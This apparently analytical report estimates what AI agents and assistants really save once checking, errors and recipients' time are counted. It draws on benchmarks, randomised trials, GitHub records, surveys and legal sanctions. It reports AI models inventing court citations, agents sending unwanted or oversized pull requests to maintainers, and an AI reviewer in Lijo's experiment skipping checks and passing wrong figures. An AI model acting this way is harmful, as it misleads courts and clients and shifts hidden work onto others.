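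In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%, and scores have risen very quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* announced a jump in mid-2026, and The Decoder reported scores of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 41.3% for that model, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

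GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval's tasks but only 6.3% of these projects. Both benchmarks require work at least as good as a professional's, so the rate must be lower here mostly because the projects are longer, involve far more visual design, and have many parts that all have to be right. Even for the same model, an acceptance rate on one kind of work is weak evidence of the rate on another.

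Whether these rates save a client money also depends on the cost of checking, which Mazeika and colleagues don't report. Checking and inference together have to cost less than wH. For the average project, that limit was $16 at 2.5%, enough for about 43 minutes of a person's time at the freelancers' rate of roughly $22 an hour. At 41.3% it is $261, or 12 hours.

If checking cost 24% of the price of the work, as in GDPval, every agent before Fable 5.2 would have lost money on these projects, while Fable 5.2 would save about 17% before inference costs. A modest-looking rise in w can turn a loss into a gain even if token prices don't change. The threshold may be lower than 24%, because trained evaluators could often reject a project quickly after finding one major flaw. Accepting a project takes longer because the evaluator has to look for flaws that may not be there.

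Mazeika and colleagues also define a measure of savings, which they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which the cost of all the projects would fall if each went to the cheapest worker who could complete it:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, M) / Σ H

with M set to infinity for any project that the agent fails. This treats failures more honestly than a plain cost ratio does. But it assumes that the client knows in advance which projects the agent will complete, so nobody pays for failed attempts or for finding out that they failed. Autoflation is best read as an upper limit on the saving from an agent that does one attempt per project.

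### What reviewing finished work can't measure

In all these studies, the model submits its work once and an expert judges it. Most people instead look at a draft, ask for changes, do the difficult parts themselves and stop when the result is good enough. That can cost less than a full review followed by a full redo, or more if the user spends an afternoon prompting a model to do something that would have taken an hour by hand. A formula with one value for w and one for R doesn't capture these differences.

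The benchmarks also leave out the work that is hardest to judge. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They dropped back-end software because their evaluation website couldn't display it. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge or on communication between people. Checking probably costs more in all these cases, so an R from either benchmark is likely to be too low for the full range of work in a typical office.

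In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rise. But they argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. For example, lawyers also decide which contracts need a summary, and graders don't see that decision.

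Nobody used the graded work either. The concierges never followed the model's guide, for example, so nobody learned whether it would have led to a double booking. Expert graders can report the mistakes they notice, which helps estimate w, but e consists of the mistakes reviewers miss. Measuring e requires planting known errors or following the work until something goes wrong.

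## Randomised trials of people working with AI

A randomised trial observes people working with AI, whereas cost estimates based on expert reviews have to assume how people would use an AI draft. Researchers randomly assign tasks or people to work with or without AI, and time everyone until the work is finished. The time with AI therefore includes writing prompts, waiting, checking, repairing and giving up on bad drafts. The control group shows how long the same kind of work takes without AI.

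If an hour of the worker's time costs W, using AI saves money when

W(T₀ − T₁) > M + (e₁ − e₀)L

where T₀ and T₁ are the hours per task without and with AI, and e₀ and e₁ are the shares of finished work that contain an undetected error. Set-up and standing costs are left out. If AI saves half an hour at $100 an hour and the tokens cost $3, it is worth using unless the extra errors cost more than $47 per task. Most trials measure T₀ and T₁ and say little about e₀ and e₁.

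### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which METR ran from February to June 2025. METR asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, on open-source projects they already worked on. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

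Before starting, the developers predicted AI would shorten the jobs by 24%. The jobs took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour, so a two-hour job cost $300 without AI. With AI the work took 19% longer, which added $57, so the AI would not have been worth using on the average job even if its tokens had been free.

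Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for output, and they also had to write prompts. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is roughly 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 minutes of waiting.

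Eleven minutes of review is modest compared with GDPval, where grading took 27% as long as the work. The larger problem was that little of the output was usable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and solved it by hand.

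Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that they needed little help. The projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The developers did have some sense of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on jobs where they expected it to save at least a third of the time.

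### How firm the slowdown is

Willison (2025), a software blogger, suspected that the trial's results mostly reflected developers still learning a new tool. More than half had never used Cursor before, and the one developer with over 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, replied that earlier trials had found time savings among people with no more experience than these developers. He added that very experienced AI users might have become worse at working without it, which would make AI look better than it is. Becker and colleagues also saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, though this doesn't show what happens after several hundred.

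The size of the slowdown depends partly on the average used. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed METR's public data and found that total hours rose by 24%. The 19% figure is lower because it is a geometric average, which gives less weight to jobs that badly overran, and times varied more with AI. An employer pays for total hours, so 24% is the better figure for a cost comparison. Both figures are uncertain because the trial had only 16 developers, and a more cautious method widens the interval around the 19% enough to just include zero.

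AI may also have sped up many of the jobs even though it slowed work down on average. Each job was done once, either with AI or without, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the jobs.

The time developers thought they had saved differed from the time they had actually saved by 39 points. This finding matters most for other evidence because it makes people's own reports hard to trust, even when they have just done the work. METR (2026) knows of no other study that has compared perceived and measured gains for the same people, so the gap could be quite different elsewhere.

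### The late-2025 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were using agents such as Claude Code. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

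METR thinks these results are a poor guide to the true effect and that the true savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

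A few such tasks can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the last task, the trial would show no saving.

However, the 47% is a saving only if the developer would otherwise have done the long task by hand, and some of METR's developers said that access to agents had changed which tasks they attempted.

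In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. AI saved developers about 6% of their time across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where they had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing, and that these resembled the ones where AI helped most, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour large savings, but even 20% could be too low if the most suitable tasks never entered the trial, because nothing in the data would resemble them.

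A 20% saving in developers' time would still be far less than the 97% saving that METR's 3% cost ratio for successful runs seems to imply. But that ratio covers only an agent completing a well-specified task alone, while the developers' hours also include specifying the task and making the result fit for use.

### Timing a person with several agents

Some developers in the follow-up couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose a developer has three tasks that would take an hour each by hand. Each needs 10 minutes of instructions, an hour of the agent's time and 10 minutes of checking. The developer starts the agents one after another, checks each result when it is ready, and finishes all three after 100 minutes.

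| Way of measuring | Per task with agents | Per task by hand | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From start to finish of each task | 80 minutes | 60 minutes | +33% |
| Total elapsed time, divided by three | 33 minutes | 60 minutes | −44% |
| Minutes of the developer's attention | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | −67% |

The same afternoon's work can look like a slowdown or a threefold gain, depending on how the time is counted. The right figure for an employer depends on what the developer did in the 40 minutes when all three agents were running. If the developer did other useful work, each task took 20 minutes, plus any time lost by switching between tasks. If the developer did not, each task took 33 minutes.

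One solution is to have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing and compare what they produce. METR has considered this, but expects it to make recruitment even harder and the results less precise. Trials could also become more expensive as AI improves, because someone has to pay for the control group's hours. For the 20-hour task, a developer without AI would need ten times as many hours as one with it.

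### A 2026 trial with designers and managers

There is still little randomised evidence on the AI tools of 2026. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested Figma Make, which turns written requests into working app designs. All four authors work for Figma, which sells the tool, but an outside research firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. Fifty product designers and 50 product managers tried to make three changes to a social media app, such as adding a dark mode. Half of each group could use Figma Make, and the rest edited the design by hand.

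Among participants who finished, those with the tool took about 20% less time on average across the three tasks. Managers' total time fell by 35%, or nearly 23 minutes, while designers' fell by 17%. In another version of the analysis, however, designers saved only three minutes, which could easily be chance. The designers' gains came from the hardest task, building a panel of comments that opens with a click.

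The tool also raised the share of managers who completed that task by 38 percentage points. Stewart and colleagues warn that this makes completion times harder to compare, because the times include only people who finished. The managers who could finish only with AI were probably slower than average, so the comparison may understate the time saving for managers.

How much money this saves depends on who would otherwise do the work. By one of Stewart and colleagues' estimates, a manager with the tool still took four or five minutes longer than a designer without it. A company that gives the work to managers instead of designers therefore saves on labour only if managers cost less per hour. It may gain in other ways, such as not having to wait for a designer to become free.

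Work was unusually easy to check in this trial. Participants only had to match a picture of the finished design, and a moderator compared their work with the picture before stopping the timer. Someone designing a new feature has no such picture and may need to consult colleagues to decide whether the AI's version is any good.

### Clinical notes and replies to patients

Doctors have taken part in several trials of AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note for the patient's file. The doctor can then check the draft from memory. In the trial described in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), 238 doctors in 14 specialties received one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX or Nabla, or worked as usual. Doctors with Nabla spent nearly 10% less time on documentation than the control group, according to the trade magazine 24x7. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may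 reduce documentation time* lists the trial's short length and single medical centre as limitations.

In a second trial, practitioners received an AI scribe in randomly ordered waves. The scribe saved them about 22 minutes a day with no loss of note quality, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

Time saved on writing notes may not shorten the working day by the same amount. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, simulated visits were not significantly shorter with a scribe, partly because doctors spent extra time reviewing and editing its notes. Documentation fell from 36.3% of the visit without a scribe to 11.2% with one, so timing only the documentation would have shown a saving of 69%.

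A much larger comparison of 8,581 clinicians, of whom 1,809 adopted scribes, shows a smaller discrepancy of the same kind, though without random assignment. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the records system overall, or less than 3% of the eight hours.

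AI-drafted replies to patients' messages save even less time. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* timed reading and writing separately. Clinicians who used a draft took a median of 53 seconds to read before acting, compared with 34 seconds for those who wrote from scratch. They then spent 74 seconds writing instead of 88. The extra reading offset the faster writing, and the total times, 153 and 157 seconds, did not differ significantly. Clinicians who threw away most of the draft took 171 seconds. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in each group may have differed.

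*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* examined 10,679 replies. Median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds for the first physicians to receive drafts, and only from 21 to 22 seconds for those who never did. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* reports that physicians in that study took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages.

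*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that time savings were inconsistent but many clinicians felt less burdened. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that both AI scribes in the 238-physician trial improved doctors' well-being. The chief health information officer at the hospital group Mass General Brigham thinks the time saved is too small to fully explain changes in burnout.

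Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing one. Some developers in METR's trial also said that working with AI took less effort, which could be one reason they thought it was faster. Less tiring work has value to an employer if it keeps doctors from leaving, but it shouldn't be counted as hours saved.

### Faster and more often wrong

A trial can also show a large time saving because people checked too little. That may have happened in a trial of management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, whose results Lijo re-examines. Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a problem that looked like ordinary consulting work but GPT-4 handled badly. Without AI, consultants averaged 37.7 minutes and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on prompting averaged 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right.

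Lijo divides the time saved by the increase in wrong answers:

11.5 minutes / 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes

Using AI on this problem was worthwhile only if correcting each extra wrong answer took less than 47 minutes of a consultant's time. At $100 an hour, that means a loss per extra wrong answer (L) of less than about $78. In the same research, consultants using GPT-4 on tasks that suited it were 25% faster and produced better work. Because AI saved time on both kinds of task, an employer who saw only the times would have had no reason to treat them differently.

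The researchers could count the errors because they knew the right answer. In ordinary work, someone would have to audit the finished product. METR's first trial has only a rough substitute for an error count, the time developers spent on corrections after a colleague reviewed their code. That time averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Mistakes that the reviewer also missed don't appear in the data, although Becker and colleagues think they were rare on projects with such high standards.

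Lijo also ran an experiment with known errors, in which an AI model reviewed financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the model let no errors through. When told that the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. At the prices Lijo set, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused losses worth 135 minutes. These numbers can't be applied to people, but the same design could be used to test people.

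### Ease of checking

The largest time saving among these trials was on a task that was very easy to check. In a 2023 trial by Peng and colleagues, which Becker and colleagues describe, developers wrote a simple web server and could see the automatic tests it had to pass. Those with an AI assistant took 56% less time than those without one.

| Work | How people could check the AI's output | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
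|---|---|---|---|
| Simple web server | Run the tests provided | −56% | No significant change in success |
| App design | Compare it with a picture | −20% | More managers finished the hardest task |
| Notes on a consultation | Remember the conversation | About −10% with Nabla | No loss in a second trial |
| Large software projects, early 2025 | Read and test the code, partly against unwritten standards | +19% | No significant change in later corrections |
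| Consulting problem unsuited to GPT-4 | The task looked routine, with little warning of errors | −30% | Wrong answers up 24.5 percentage points |

In the first four rows, the savings shrink as checking gets harder. The consultants still saved time on work that was hard to check, but its quality fell. When output is hard to check, people can spend the time to check it properly or let more errors through. METR's developers had a reason to take the time because their code had to pass a colleague's review. The trials also differ in their models, dates and participants' experience, so the table is only suggestive.

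### Other people's time, and work without people

Even an accurate measure of the worker's time leaves out the time other people spend. METR counted the hours developers spent responding to reviews but not the reviewers' own hours. With AI, developers wrote 47% more code for the same expected amount of work. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, reviewers had more to read and future developers will have more to maintain. Patients likewise have to read the longer replies their doctors send.

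These trials also can't show what an agent would save if it worked alone, because a person was involved in every task. With full delegation, T₁ falls to almost nothing, and the saving depends mainly on M and on how many costly errors get through. Measuring that saving would require assigning tasks at random to people or unsupervised agents, then having auditors check all the finished work without knowing who did it. Lijo recommends such blind audits for trials of assisted work too. They would make trials more expensive, and few of these trials have included them.

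## Workplace records and surveys

Many trials follow a few hundred people or fewer on a limited set of tasks. Software sites and company systems record what happened to tens of thousands of ordinary tasks, and surveys reach people whose work leaves no such record. Neither usually has a control group. Records also omit most of the human time. For example, a log shows when a reviewer approved a change but not how long they spent reading it.

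### Pull requests by AI agents

On GitHub, a site where programmers share software projects, anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers can merge it into the project, ask for corrections, close it or leave it open. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (January 2026), Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that five AI agents had written for projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Maintainers merged 71.5% of them. The agents studied are older than those now in use.

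| Agent | Pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |

Codex wrote about two-thirds of the pull requests, so the overall merge rate mostly reflects that agent's results. Without Codex, the rate is 51%. Differences in merge rate between agents may not reflect the quality of their code. If users can discard an agent's bad attempts before opening a pull request, maintainers see only the better ones, and the agent's merge rate rises.

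A merge rate is also a rough substitute for the acceptance rate w, which counts only work that is usable as delivered. It can be too high because maintainers sometimes merge a pull request after several rounds of corrections, and too low because pull requests that are still open count as unmerged.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two studies in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than human-written ones. The first looked at popular projects. The second compared pull requests that developers made with Claude Code with ones they wrote themselves in the same projects. Less skilled users therefore can't explain the agent's lower rate in the second study, although the developers may have given it different kinds of work.

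Maintainers merged 84% of changes to documentation but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make a program run faster. All five agents did better on documentation than on performance. One likely reason is that a maintainer can check documentation by reading it, whereas checking a claimed speed-up means running the program under realistic conditions. Unmerged pull requests also tended to be larger, and each additional failed automatic check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%.

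Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests to find out why maintainers had rejected them, and 562 were still accessible. In 228 cases, no person had engaged with the pull request. Another 142 duplicated work in other pull requests, and 99 failed automatic builds or tests. Only 34 were rejected mainly because the code was incorrect or incomplete. But the quality of the 228 ignored pull requests is unknown, so the sample can't show how often the agents' code was wrong.

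Ignoring a pull request takes a maintainer almost no time, and it can be sensible when a review would probably take more effort than the change is worth. The agent's user still pays for the tokens and gets nothing for them. Duplicate pull requests are similarly wasteful, since nobody would have paid a programmer to do the work twice.

These records provide little information about review time. Unmerged pull requests received slightly more comments and revisions than merged ones, but a maintainer can read code for an hour without leaving a comment. The records also stop at the merge, so a merged change that breaks something six months later counts as a success, even though it belongs in e, the rate of undetected errors.

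### Code inside companies

AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but about 88% of code changes there still needed a human to steer or contribute.

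The 88% figure can't be converted into a cost, because "steer or contribute" could mean one sentence of advice or a day's work. For every 100 changes, five minutes on each of the 88 would total about seven hours, and an hour on each would total 88 hours. The figure does show that the typical change is not the work of an agent alone, contrary to what a comparison of token costs with a programmer's wage assumes.

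Two studies cited in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) measure how much more software developers produce with agents. Sarkar found that companies merged 39% more pull requests after the code editor Cursor made its agent the default, and that experienced developers moved from typing code to planning and supervising. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that autonomous agents raised coding activity by 180%. The gains were smaller at later stages of production, at 50% for projects and 30% for releases, the versions that users receive.

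If the 180% rise in coding activity and the 30% rise in releases apply to the same developers, each release now takes about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before. A company that calculated its costs per line of code would then greatly overestimate its savings per release. Demirer and colleagues' results are consistent with human bottlenecks such as review, although some of the extra code may have been experiments that nobody intended to release.

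### Perplexity's estimate with human time included

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* also contains the best evidence that human time adds little to the cost of using AI. It uses data from Perplexity, a company that sells an AI search engine and, since February 2026, an agent called Computer. A user describes a result, and Computer searches, writes code, creates files and operates other services to produce it. The study estimates that tasks which take a person 269 minutes with the search engine take 36 minutes with Computer. The cost, including wages for the human time, falls by 94%.

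The study starts from 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same user typed nearly identical first requests into both products. Perplexity's servers recorded that Computer ran for an average of 26 minutes per session. Nobody recorded how long the users worked, so for Computer the study assumes 10 minutes per task for writing the request and reviewing the output. Adding the 26 minutes of running time gives the total of 36 minutes. The cost falls by more than the time does because the running time carries no wage cost.

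To estimate how long a person would take without Computer, the study goes through the log of each Computer session and assigns minutes to every action the search engine can't do. A terminal command counts as 5 minutes, editing a file as 10, writing a new file as 15 and a click in a web application as half a minute. Searching and reading count as zero. The total averages 269 minutes.

This method counts the agent's detours as time a person would have spent. If Computer ran 20 failed commands before finding one that worked, the human baseline would grow by 100 minutes, even if a skilled person would have got it right the first time. The study reports that each extra step widens the time saving by 2.39 minutes, but much of that pattern results from the method itself, which calculates the baseline by adding up time for each step.

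A second estimate avoids the problem by using a language model that was given only the user's request, not the log. The model estimated the human time at 227 minutes, which lowers the saving only slightly, to 84% of the time and 93% of the cost. However, this calculation still uses the 10 minutes of oversight, and the human time is a model's guess rather than a measurement. In interviews with 25 active users, those who gave figures reported a median speed-up of about 25 times, but regular users are likely to be the people a product helps most.

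The study also finds that Computer would still be cheaper on average unless the human baseline were 16 times too long or oversight took 260 minutes, 26 times as long as assumed. In the least favourable fields, the limits are 8 times for the baseline and 12 times for oversight.

In those tests, only one assumption changes at a time and every result counts as usable. The table below changes more than one assumption at once and allows for unusable results. It uses a wage of $45 an hour and model charges of $5 per task, which reproduce the published saving.

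| Assumptions | Cost without Computer | Cost with Computer | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published: 269 minutes by hand, 10 of oversight | $202 | $13 | 94% |
| Oversight takes 27% as long as the work, or 73 minutes | $202 | $59 | 71% |
| The same, and a person redoes one task in five | $202 | $100 | 51% |
| Work by hand takes a quarter as long, and oversight takes an hour | $50 | $50 | 1% |

The 27% is GDPval's ratio of grading time to working time. A saving of 71% would still be large, and the saving disappears only in the last row, which combines two big errors. On the published assumptions, comparing inference cost with wages works well for a buyer. A buyer who looked only at the $5 inference cost would expect to save $197 per task and would save $189.

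The results depend heavily on whether oversight takes a fixed amount of time or grows with the task. In the study's theory, a task with s steps costs

C = f + m × s

where f is the fixed cost of delegating and checking, and m is the cost of each step. An agent has a higher f than a search engine but a lower m, so it saves more on longer tasks. If checking instead takes 27% as long as the work however long the task is, the agent can never make a person more than 3.7 times faster. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one company, but they mostly delegated small tasks that were easy to review afterwards. They therefore provide little evidence about long ones.

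Judging by Perplexity's own logs, 10 minutes may be too short. Computer sessions averaged 5.3 user messages, so 10 minutes would leave less than two minutes to write each message and read the response. In 38% of sessions, Computer also paused to ask for approval, information or files.

The logs don't directly measure whether the work was right. The study estimates satisfaction from the user's next message and finds medium or high dissatisfaction after 1.3% of Computer's responses, compared with 2.9% of the search engine's. This method misses errors users didn't notice and users who gave up without replying.

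Perplexity supplied the data and employs one of the study's authors, Jerry Ma. Another, Jeremy Yang, is at Harvard Business School. The users were early adopters, and many were heavy users and paying subscribers. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang describes the sizes of the savings as "approximate orders of magnitude".

### What people say about their own time

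Surveys can cover time that isn't logged, but METR's first trial suggests that people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI. They can probably report more reliably on things they experienced directly, such as receiving a document full of mistakes.

In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of people who use coding agents, 67 respondents described how they had lost time. Of these, 49% mentioned wrong or low-quality output, including errors that looked plausible. Another 24% mentioned technical problems such as outages and quota limits, 21% mentioned prompting and steering, and 18% mentioned checking. Some said that checking and prompting could take more time than the agent saved. Even so, respondents who reported losing time didn't rate their productivity lower than the others did.

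The survey's question about hours saved covered only the respondent's own tool, not the time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. It also left out mental effort, which barely correlated with the reported hours saved (0.11). One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired".

Scientists also report large time savings. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing. Google sells AI to scientists, which is a reason for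 some caution about the reported time savings, but less about the backlog findings.

When a backlog of untested ideas is growing, the cost of an idea can fall while the cost of a result stays the same. Suppose researchers at a laboratory think of 10 hypotheses a month and have the equipment to test four. If AI doubles that to 20 at no extra cost, each hypothesis costs half as much, but the laboratory still tests four. It gains only if AI helps the researchers choose better ones to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes validation as the new bottleneck in science.

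Results from the wider workforce are more mixed. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a representative survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries. Many said AI had made them more efficient or innovative, but more than a quarter said it had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks. Both groups could be right, because an employee whose colleagues all write faster may have more to read.

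### Costs shifted to recipients

Someone who sends AI output without checking it saves time but leaves the checking to the recipient. *AI Debt* (2026) compares this to technical debt, the future work that programmers create when they take shortcuts. It defines AI debt as the accumulated obligation to fix AI-generated work that people produced faster than they validated it. The debt has a principal and an interest rate, and it often falls on someone other than the person who incurred it, who may be a judge, teacher, manager or client.

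In the contract example, the principal might be the review that a lawyer skips before sending the summary to a manager. The interest would be the extra work that builds up while the error remains. If the summary gives the wrong notice period, correcting it on the first day takes a few minutes, but a month later three departments may have made plans around the wrong date.

The number of recipients also matters. Suppose an employee saves 40 minutes by having AI write a report, but the report is so padded that each reader needs five extra minutes. The company gains 25 minutes if three people read it and loses 10 if ten do, although the employee can truthfully report saving 40 in both cases. *AI Debt* therefore argues for measuring AI's effect on the whole workflow, not only on its immediate user.

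In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI as shifting work to recipients, who had to verify claims, cut padding or redo the work. A label that merely asked the reader to check for accuracy didn't help much. One respondent said of such labels, "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

BetterUp Labs coined the term "workslop" for polished but empty AI output. According to profc's *Is Human Laziness The Real Problem With LLMs?*, 40% of respondents to a BetterUp Labs survey said they had received workslop from colleagues. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) puts the cost of rework at $9 million a year for companies that adopted AI most eagerly. That total is hard to interpret without the company's size, since it would be $900 per employee at a company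 of 10,000 people and $9,000 at a company of 1,000.

Neither figure measures how much of the problem is new. Colleagues sent each other bad reports before AI, so only the increase counts as a cost of AI. An increase is likely, though, because the time it took to write a long report used to discourage people from sending many.

In one documented case, from open-source software, the recipient worked outside the sender's organisation. Ehsani and colleagues read rejected pull requests, including one so large that a maintainer replied, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". A sender using an agent may produce a large change in only a few minutes, but the maintainer has to understand all of it before merging. By refusing, this maintainer passed work back to the sender, who would have to split the change into smaller parts.

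The comment doesn't show how long a review would have taken. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, give a very rough indication. They spent about 100 hours working out why maintainers had closed 326 of the agents' bug fixes without merging them, or about 18 minutes each. They were classifying failures, which may take more or less time than deciding whether to merge. At 18 minutes each, ten unwanted pull requests a week would take a maintainer three hours. Many maintainers are volunteers, so those hours may not appear in any company's accounts.

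Journals have a similar problem. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that when authors submit AI-assisted research they haven't fully checked, they leave the checking to peer reviewers, who can't realistically reconstruct every analysis. Reviewers increasingly use AI too, and if they rely on one model to check another's output without expert scrutiny, a paper can pass review although nobody has verified it. The proposed remedy is for authors to give reviewers a compact map of what each conclusion depends on and what remains unchecked, which moves part of the work back to the authors.

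### Where records and surveys disagree

Perplexity's logs show serious dissatisfaction after 1.3% of responses, while 40% of BetterUp's respondents had received workslop. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of responses and the second a share of people. Someone who receives 40 AI-written documents, each with an independent 1.3% chance of being bad, has a 41% chance of receiving at least one that is bad. The logs also record the reaction of the person who asked for the work, who may be satisfied with a document that causes trouble for its next reader.

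There is a similar gap between hours saved and work finished. The scientists' seven hours would be more than a sixth of a 40-hour week, yet many of the scientists have more untested ideas than before. Among Demirer and colleagues' developers, coding activity rose far more than releases did. When asked about time saved, people usually think of their own part of the work, while a release also depends on everyone who reviews, tests and approves it. Releases are the better measure for working out the cost of a usable result, though a trivial update counts the same as a major one.

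Checking appears to be a larger burden in surveys than in records, and on this point the surveys are probably closer to the truth. Repositories don't record reading unless the reader comments. A maintainer who spends half an hour reading a pull request and then closes it without commenting looks the same in the data as one who never opened it.

The survey of 47 countries also raises doubts about the records themselves. Of the employees who used AI, 61% said they had avoided revealing it and 55% said they had presented AI-generated material as their own. Repository studies can identify an agent's work only if something marks it as such, so they count as human any code that a programmer copied from an AI system and submitted under their own name. If maintainers reject such code more often than code people wrote themselves, the true gap between human and AI work is wider than the records show.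 But if programmers check it carefully before submitting it, the records leave out some of the best results that people get with AI.

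## Court cases, insurance and required supervision

When a reviewer misses a mistake, the cost comes later as a fine, a refund, a lost case or a claim for damages, and it can fall on people who never chose to use AI. Published cases give some idea of L, the loss from an undetected error, and of how much of that loss would appear in the buyer's own accounts.

### Who pays for mistakes

Some of the clearest cases involve lawyers who filed invented citations. A language model can generate convincing references to judgments that don't exist, and a lawyer who doesn't look them up may submit them to a court. One Canadian lawyer who used such citations had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, the province's legal regulator, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). An expert called it the highest such figure from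 any Canadian court or tribunal.

Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the attorney responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. The payment largely covers a review that the attorney skipped and other lawyers had to do. It doesn't include whatever the attorney's client lost when the case ended.

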